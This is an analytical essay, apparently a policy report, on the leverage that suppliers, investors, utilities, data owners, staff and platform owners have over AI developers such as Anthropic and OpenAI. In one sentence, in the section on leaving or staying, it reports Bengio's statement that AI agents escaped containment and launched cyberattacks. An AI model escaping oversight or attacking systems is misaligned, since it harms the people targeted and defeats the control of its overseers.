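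Anthropic acknowledges that it depends on cloud companies that compete with it. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) quotes the company's warnings that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn enough about its operations to help them compete against it. A cloud company could do either without ending the relationship. It could deliver new capacity late, for example, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

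### A contract that either side can end

SpaceX and Anthropic can threaten each other much more openly. Their first agreement, worth $1.25 billion a month, was to run from May 2026 to May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the cost of the deal, which has since grown, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither company can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other.

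The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion at the scale of the original deal. If that cost has grown in proportion to the monthly rent, it is now $7.4 billion to $12.4 billion. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion in rent for each month the capacity stood empty, so a vacancy of two and a half to four months would cost it about as much as the move would cost Anthropic.

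SpaceX could probably find a new tenant faster than that while compute is scarce, or it could give the chips to xAI. But it would risk a great deal of income, because one customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Each company can therefore try hold-up against the other, most obviously over price.

Unlike chipmakers, SpaceX also has a motive to delay Anthropic's models, because it owns a competing developer, xAI. If SpaceX demanded a delay, Anthropic would see it as an attack by a rival, and competition authorities might agree.

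Anthropic would be most exposed in the spring of 2027. SpaceX could withdraw the first part of its capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion before October 2027 under the $213.8 billion in conditional and terminable deals, so most of that capacity would arrive too late to help.

### Who depends on whom?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could manage without the revenue they get from Anthropic, but cutting it off would still hurt them because they own shares in it. Amazon valued its investment at $238.7 billion on 30 September. If a dispute reduced that by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to it.

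Smaller suppliers are in a weaker position. Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 39% of revenue at Akamai and at Broadcom, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, and about 23 times revenue at Nscale, a young data-centre company. A supplier like Nscale is building for a tenant it could not replace, so the assets are cospecialised and Anthropic has more bargaining power.

But dependent suppliers are also financially fragile. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Musk runs one of their competitors and had reason to exaggerate, but if he is even partly right, banks influence how much compute Anthropic gets. They would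 ask about repayment, and about safety only if a safety problem threatened the loan.

OpenAI began with a much more lopsided arrangement. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of its cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft was also a major shareholder. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

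OpenAI was already spreading its compute purchases across suppliers. In 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of compute from Amazon over seven years, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported a $300 billion contract with Oracle over about five years. The Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year. These deals reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, and the Oracle contract would make Oracle heavily dependent on OpenAI.

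### Division of labour or control?

On one view, these partnerships are an efficient division of labour. Cloud companies know how to build data centres, developers know how to train models, and neither has to give up its other partners. Anthropic's contracts fit this description fairly well. It sells Claude through all three large clouds and treats its chips as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). It spent years developing the software that assigns work to different chips.

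Competition authorities have worried that a large cloud company could gain control of a developer without buying it. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers, restrict other firms' access to compute and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Britain's competition authority found in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

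The filings better support the first view on control and the second on information. Amazon and Google have no votes on ordinary company business, and Anthropic can run Claude on another company's chips. But both know a good deal about a competitor's plans, because Anthropic has to tell them years ahead how much capacity it wants. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing, milestones and unpaid rent, but cautions that this does not show they have used them to pressure Anthropic.

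### What investors can do

Shareholders normally influence a company by electing its directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' single share lets them choose the other three. The plan to give the founders supervoting power was reportedly meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders (The Information, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering, and none of those shares has a general vote.

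The founders can lose their majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the special share disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Outside investors could therefore gain real power later, though the trust would still elect most of the board.

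The trust is the only body outside management with a clear way to change Anthropic's conduct. Its trustees could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive or delay a model. They also choose their own successors, so investors cannot easily remove them. Their backgrounds are in global health, national security, central banking and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

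The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's trust, public shareholders and compute partners cannot now stop its next training run. This is fair for the shareholders and mostly fair for the partners, but it seems too strong for the trust, which elects a majority of the board. The essay itself makes an exception for boards that answer to something other than the share price. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the trustees would act in a serious dispute with the founders.

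Investors can influence a developer without a vote on its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and the board soon took him back. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work itself. The offer helped to reverse a decision by directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its investors.

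### Money with conditions attached

Anthropic's investors have already set conditions, most of which reward growth. Google can defer part of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic would find both sums harder to get if it trained fewer models for the sake of safety.

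These sums have mattered less since the listing. Google, Amazon and AMD could still provide about $27.5 billion in conditional money. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, on top of the $131.9 billion it already had. The conditional money equals only 11% of those two amounts combined, so Anthropic could refuse it if an investor asked for too much.

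Lenders have more flexibility, because they can change a loan's interest rate instead of withdrawing the loan. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic as payment for leased chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a breach period carry 13%. On the full amount, the extra four percentage points would cost $1.68 billion a year. A lender could charge the same penalty if a developer skipped an outside safety test. This would work only if the developer wanted the loan, and Anthropic's own funds are three and a half times the cost of its next year of compute.

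That cash helps much less against suppliers. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. If a big supplier withdrew, Anthropic could pay for a replacement but might not find enough chips at any price. Cash also doesn't remove the pressure to keep selling. At next year's average rate, Anthropic would owe nearly $18 billion over a three-month delay to a new model, although it could keep earning from its existing ones.

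Going public has given Anthropic's small shareholders a new right to sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders need 2% of the stock to sue over that duty if the company is private, but $2 million of stock is enough if it is listed. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion. Courts give directors wide discretion, so a shareholder would probably lose a case about the timing of a release, but the suit could still force the board to explain its decision.

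### Can developers build their own way out?

Under its plan for dedicated data centres, called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will mostly rent rather than own. Outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini puts rent under the first leases at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects this approach to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

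The plan does reduce one kind of dependence, because a landlord with no model of its own gains nothing by delaying Claude or studying Anthropic's plans. Anthropic can also reserve buildings early and choose the chips later, when it knows more about its needs, which improves its bargaining position with chip designers. A partner that has constructed a building for one tenant also has a strong reason to keep that tenant satisfied.

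Other kinds of leverage remain. The chips still come from the same few factories, and Broadcom becomes a landlord, a lender and a shareholder at once. A government would have as much authority over a dedicated American data centre as over one of Amazon's, but it would lose a powerful intermediary, because Amazon already has staff who check what its customers do.

### Electricity, land and local votes

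Every data centre needs electricity, whoever owns it, and grids grow slowly. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, warned that new sites needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years for a connection. New power plants also face delays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to completion.

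Delays like these would give utilities great leverage if they could choose their customers freely. Most cannot, because American regulators generally require utilities to serve customers in their area without unfair discrimination. A utility that demanded safety tests from a developer would soon have to defend the demand to its regulator. The conditions officials do set concern costs and reliability. Since 2025 Ohio has made large new data centres served by the utility AEP pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A Texas law of the same year lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency to protect the grid.

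Developers can also avoid the queue by generating their own power. xAI built the first stage of Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. Residents objected to the pollution, but the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. Anthropic, which took no part in the dispute, now rents the site and benefits from the outcome.

Local opposition has since become much broader. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

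A single local refusal mostly changes a project's location, because the developer can go to the next county or rent from someone who already has permission. Each refusal also makes the tax revenue more tempting to towns that might accept the project. Ballot measures are a poor way to bargain over models, because voters can accept or reject a restriction but cannot negotiate a testing schedule, and a county planning office has nobody to check that a developer follows one.

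Opposition to data centres has changed some of what companies do. In early 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that their data centres cause for consumers. These promises address the complaints residents made, but would not have been enough if voters had asked for slower AI development.

Many refusals together could slow the whole industry. If total computing capacity were growing 3.3-fold a year and the refusals delayed all new capacity by six months, the total at any given date would be about 45% lower than without the delay. Developers would recover part of this loss by building abroad or making better use of existing chips. The delay would affect careful and careless developers alike, and it would favour those that already had large data centres.

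A state government could do more than its towns, since it can set one rule for every site within its borders and hire inspectors. It would have the most leverage over data centres that are already running, because moving a planned building to another state costs a developer far less than moving a finished one. But using this power against existing sites would give companies a reason to build the next ones elsewhere, unless other states adopted the same rule.

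## Do data owners and research staff have leverage?

Data owners and research staff have much leverage only if they act together. Developers need text and researchers, but training data and research skill are spread across many thousands of people, so a developer can easily do without one author's books or one employee. Both groups also face competition from AI, which already writes some training data and does some research.

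Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give a rough idea of how large a data boycott would have to be. Part of a language model's prediction error comes from the limited amount of text it trained on. They estimated that this part is proportional to

$$D^{-0.28}$$

where *D* is the amount of text. If owners withheld a tenth of it, this part of the error would rise by about 3%. If they withheld half, it would rise by about 21%. The estimate treats all text as interchangeable, so it understates the position of anyone who owns the only good source on a subject.

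### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Who can withhold it | How | What developers can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Site owners and the companies that carry their traffic | Blocking crawlers; copyright suits | Old copies, other sites, synthetic text |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, forums, record companies | Paywalls; refusing a licence; copyright suits | Other archives, scanned print, works out of copyright |
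| Expert-made training tasks | Experts and the firms that recruit them | Refusing the work; exclusive contracts | Other experts, tasks that software can check |
| Private business records | The businesses | Contracts; keeping the records on their own systems | Records from willing companies, simulated offices |

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year owners had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a popular web dataset, and 28% of its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. One such company can organise a boycott among owners who don't know each other. But developers keep the copies they made earlier, so blocking mostly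 protects new pages.

Owners of large archives can bargain on their own. Reddit's licence to Google was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and News Corp's 2024 licence to OpenAI more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month in March 2026, so a year of the News Corp licence costs it less than one day's revenue. Archive owners also compete with each other. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI, but it licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025.

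Expert-made tasks are problems that doctors, lawyers or programmers write and grade so that a model can practise on them. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of such work, and OpenAI and Google soon cut back their business with it. The two companies could turn to competitors such as Mercor and Surge, because the experts were free to work for anyone. The experts have more leverage in fields where only a person can judge the answer than in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass a proof checker or a software test.

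Private business records, such as contracts and internal emails, are useful for training models to do office work, and web crawlers can't reach them. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default. But as a business uses a model, it learns things that help the developer keep it as a customer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a company that has already built a product on one developer's model pays less to adapt that model again, and loses the saving if it switches.

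Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, can replace some data of all four kinds. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose rare information and eventually degrade. Later researchers largely avoided this problem by keeping the original human text in the training data. Developers already have huge stores of human text, so their need for it gives its owners little new leverage.

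### What copyright owners have won

American copyright disputes over AI mostly depend on *fair use*, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original.

Authors and publishers could bargain effectively with Anthropic over pirated books because a class action allowed three writers to sue on behalf of thousands of others. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library". Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval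 in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

But Anthropic paid the $3,000 for pirating books, not for permission to train on them. Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under that ruling, Anthropic can buy and scan a second-hand copy if it can't agree on a price with an author, so the author cannot charge much more than that would cost. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The whole settlement equals less than eight days of what Anthropic owes for compute and infrastructure in the year to September 2027.

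Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the evidence before the court. Chhabria suggested that authors with better evidence could win by showing that a flood of AI-written books had reduced demand for theirs, a theory called market dilution.

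Copyright owners won a clearer victory in September 2026, in the first American appeals court ruling on AI training. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are not under copyright. To train it, Ross used sample questions from about 25,000 memos. The contractors who wrote the memos took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for the legal database Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*.

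Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had stopped Ross long before winning the appeal. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford such a case for decades. Ross could also have paid lawyers to write new questions. The ruling is therefore a warning to developers that sell a substitute for a source they trained on, but it gives most authors little help against a general chatbot.

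### Did copyright change how models are built?

So far, copyright owners have mainly changed what data costs and where developers get it. The largest undecided case could go further. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, and the court had not ruled on fair use by early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). American law normally sets minimum damages of $750 per work. If the publishers won on every work and each counted separately, OpenAI would owe at least $8.1 billion, or about four months of revenue at its March 2026 rate.

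The newspaper's original complaint also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. That would be a much stronger threat than refusing a licence. OpenAI can replace one newspaper with others before training, but it has no reliable way to remove the newspaper's articles from a trained model and might have to train a new one. Copyright owners could use this threat to hold up a developer, much as the newspaper publisher could pressure the owner of an installed printing press, although a judge can choose to award only money.

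Publishers have more leverage when a chatbot looks up current pages, because old copies don't contain today's news. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side in the case. The foundation argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A publisher that won on this point could make OpenAI change its product without making it change how it trains models.

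The US government has taken the developers' side. In a filing of 1 September 2026, the Justice Department argued that requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). But the department treated training separately from any infringing text a model might later produce, as the law professor Matthew Sag notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. *Scoop: DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that key agencies did not expect the filing, so the rest of the government may be less committed to this position.

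European law gives owners more control over what goes into a model by letting them opt out of commercial data mining. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the American filing with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, under which developers that offer models in the EU should respect these opt-outs wherever they train. But owners will struggle to check whether developers comply, because developers keep most of their training data secret.

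None of these disputes has given anyone a say over safety tests or release dates. A publisher could in theory license its archive only to developers that accept outside testing, but it would lose income to publishers that did not require it.

### What the protests of 2026 changed

Research staff can see whether a developer ran a safety test and what the results were, an advantage that publishers and chipmakers lack. They can also easily leave for a competitor, because California, where the largest American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid it. But their shares give them a strong reason to stay, especially before the shares *vest* (become theirs to keep).

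Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before his shares would have vested. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that his post about the danger of human extinction had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The resignation changed the public discussion. OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns at the end of the month, but the timing alone does not show that Coxon influenced the decision.

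David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. When Robinson left, the company lost an experienced author of the documents outsiders use to judge its models, but a developer can appoint someone else to write them.

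On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, OpenAI weakened its staff's main source of leverage, their ability to tell outsiders what is happening.

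The day before, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) had asked researchers to consider leaving. He argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He offered an alternative employer, his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But he asked each reader to make a personal decision and did not propose a common demand or date, and a developer can replace people who leave one at a time.

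### Why the 2023 revolt worked

OpenAI's staff had much more power in the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept Microsoft's job offer unless the directors resigned and brought him back, and he returned within five days. The offer gave the staff an excellent fallback, whereas the board risked being left with almost no employees.

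The OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return also had money to protect. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ruined the sale. A joint demand for slower development would be harder to organise, since it could make employees' shares less valuable. It would also be harder to check whether the company had slowed down than whether Altman was back.

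Staff have sometimes won demands that cost their employer money. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire the following year, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

### Is it better to leave or to stay?

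Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the main risk of leaving is that the people who care most about an organisation's failings tend to go first, so it loses those most likely to demand improvement. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 safety researchers would refuse to approve a dangerous release. If 20 of them resign and the developer replaces them with people who would approve it, only ten potential objectors remain. Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than the public.

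This objection assumes that those who stay would object, since someone who would never refuse an order gives up little influence by leaving. But Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which colleagues accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

Supporters of public resignations can also reply that governments have powers employees lack, and that a warning from someone who gave up valuable shares is hard to dismiss as marketing. AFP (2026) reported in mid-September that fears about AI had intensified as workers resigned with warnings. However, the main evidence in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given a week later, was that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, not that researchers had resigned. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the council very similar warnings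 while still running their companies. Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time.

Employees who resign probably influence governments more when they reveal facts that officials could not otherwise learn. Coxon's warning mostly drew attention to a danger that executives had already acknowledged. Employees who know of a failed test or a broken promise could contribute much more, but confidentiality rules may stop them from publishing what they know. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside testers such as METR.

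## Who controls developers' access to users?

A developer with enough chips, data and staff still has to get its model to users. Other companies own many of the routes, including phone operating systems, messaging services and cloud marketplaces. These companies have charged fees, favoured their own models and shut out rivals, but they have set few safety conditions. The best-known developers can also reach many users directly, so they could refuse a condition they found too burdensome.

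### The main routes

| Route | Who owns it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Website and app | The developer | Set its own terms and prices |
| Phone systems and app stores | Apple, Google | Preinstall an assistant, take a commission, reject an app |
| Browsers and search | Google, Apple, Microsoft | Choose the default, show its own AI answers first |
| Messaging | Meta, in much of the world | Ban rival chatbots or charge them |
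| Office software | Microsoft, Google | Choose which models work in documents and email |
| Cloud marketplaces | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Keep part of each sale, promote one developer's models |

No public figures compare all these routes. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, although no major phone maker had made ChatGPT its main assistant. That same month, Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app, which comes with many Android phones. The marketplaces matter more among businesses. Peterson's estimates of marketplace fees imply that about half of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through them.

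Defaults can strongly affect which products people use. Bing had about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, according to evidence in the US case against Google. Google had nearly 90% of American searches overall. The difference arises partly because people who prefer Google often install its Chrome browser instead. Defaults have done less for paid AI products. By January 2026, Microsoft had sold its Copilot assistant to about 3% of the 450 million paid users of its business office software.

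### What would a refusal cost?

The bargaining model also applies to routes. Suppose a route's owner keeps a share *f* of each sale, and a share *x* of customers would buy directly from the developer if the owner dropped its model. Ignoring the cost of running the model, for every $100 of sales through the route the developer would accept a condition costing up to

$$100(1-f-x)$$

Apple's standard commission on a subscription is 30% in the first year, so the developer keeps $70 of every $100 subscribers pay. If half the subscribers would move to the developer's website, leaving the store would reduce that to $50, so Apple could impose other conditions costing the developer up to $20 before leaving became the better choice. If 70% would move, the developer would lose nothing by leaving. At the 16% commission that Peterson estimates for cloud marketplaces, the limit with half the customers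 moving is $34. As with chips, a high price leaves less room for other conditions. The calculation leaves out people who would never have found the product without the store, who matter most to a new developer.

American courts have weakened Apple's control over payments. In 2025 a federal judge ordered Apple to let apps send customers to outside payment pages without owing it a commission. Apple has challenged the order, and the US Supreme Court (2026) will hear its dispute with the games company Epic on 11 January 2027.

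### Google has to buy its defaults every year

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made its search engine the default. Under one of these contracts, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. By the time Mehta considered remedies, chatbots were answering many of the questions people used to type into search engines. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies In United States v. Google* (2025) explains that Google wanted narrower rules for generative AI because the original finding had not covered it, but Mehta generally sided with the government.

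The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) has four main terms for Gemini:

- Google cannot make phone makers distribute Gemini in order to get the Google Play store or other Google apps.
- It cannot pay phone makers or carriers to keep out rival AI products.
- It can pay for Gemini's placement, but only under contracts of up to a year.
- If it pays Apple to make Gemini the default in one feature, such as Siri, it cannot require the same in another feature or on another device. Apple must remain free to promote rivals.

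The terms took effect in February 2026 and last six years. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, writing that the plaintiffs had "overreached" (opinion reproduced in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that Google keeps the means it used to break the law. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

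This criticism is stronger for search than for AI. Mehta called the market for generative AI "highly competitive" and found that Google's models had no distinct quality advantage (Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). But Google can use its search profits to outbid OpenAI for default placement. State enforcers told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

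Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The appeal could still make the terms for Gemini stricter or remove them.

### Apple puts Gemini behind Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models, including those behind Siri, on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for the model. This reverses the direction of payment in search, where Google pays Apple for access to users. Mehta's one-year limit probably does not apply, because his order covers AI products that Google offers, and Siri is Apple's product.

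Apple also decides which rival chatbots people see in Siri. The Siri app in iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone software, opens with Apple's assistant but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). In June, Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) noted that Apple's announcements did not include a rumoured choice of other chatbots. MacRumors later reported on hidden code that would let Claude work inside Siri the same way ChatGPT does (*Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows*, 2026).

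If Apple can replace Gemini easily, it can demand a lot from Google about how the model behaves in Siri. Apple has much less influence over how Google trains Gemini for everyone else, because Apple's $1 billion is about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

### Meta shuts rivals out of WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from the software that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp and asked them to move to its own app. Unlike ChatGPT, smaller assistants that people knew mainly through WhatsApp could not withstand losing access to it.

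Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp in December 2025, before the ban took effect. The European Commission opened an investigation that month and later extended it to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Meta let rivals return in March for a fee. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered a free month in May.

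On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is fair as it applies to OpenAI, but Meta had voluntarily offered the same terms until January. The Commission's full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

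### How quickly can an authority act?

Italy acted about ten weeks after Meta announced the ban, and the Commission acted after just under eight months. The American search case took more than five years from complaint to final judgment. The Commission could move faster because it used *interim measures*, temporary orders it can issue before deciding whether a company has broken the law. To issue them, it must show an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to Ribera, the Commission had last used this power in 2019.

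Even so, the ban and then the fee kept rivals out for nearly five months in most of Europe, long enough for a small company to lose its users or run out of money. If Meta disobeys the Commission, the Commission could fine it up to about $20 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, and add penalties of up to $28 million a day.

### Who gains when an authority opens a route?

These authorities have mostly removed the leverage of companies that own a route to users, but have gained little leverage of their own over the developers who use it. OpenAI, for example, owes the Commission nothing in return for access to WhatsApp. The order did affect Meta, which is itself a developer, but only in how it treats rival assistants.

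Opening a route to users can make it harder for the company that controls it to impose safety conditions. Meta has to offer its old terms to every general-purpose assistant, so adding a requirement for outside safety tests would probably break the order unless the Commission agreed to the change.

Under one exception in Mehta's judgment, a developer can apply to become a "Qualified Competitor", which entitles it to some of Google's search data at cost and to search results for its own users. The developer must meet data-security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, and pose no risk to national security. It must also plan to compete in search or search advertising, and it must requalify every year. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee.

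Here officials attach conditions to a complementary asset, Google's search results, and have auditors to check compliance. However, the conditions do not cover model safety, and a developer with another source of search results can avoid them by not using Google's. The leverage is also designed to shrink. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year, and that limit falls over five years so that competitors build their own search systems.

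### Have app stores set safety conditions?

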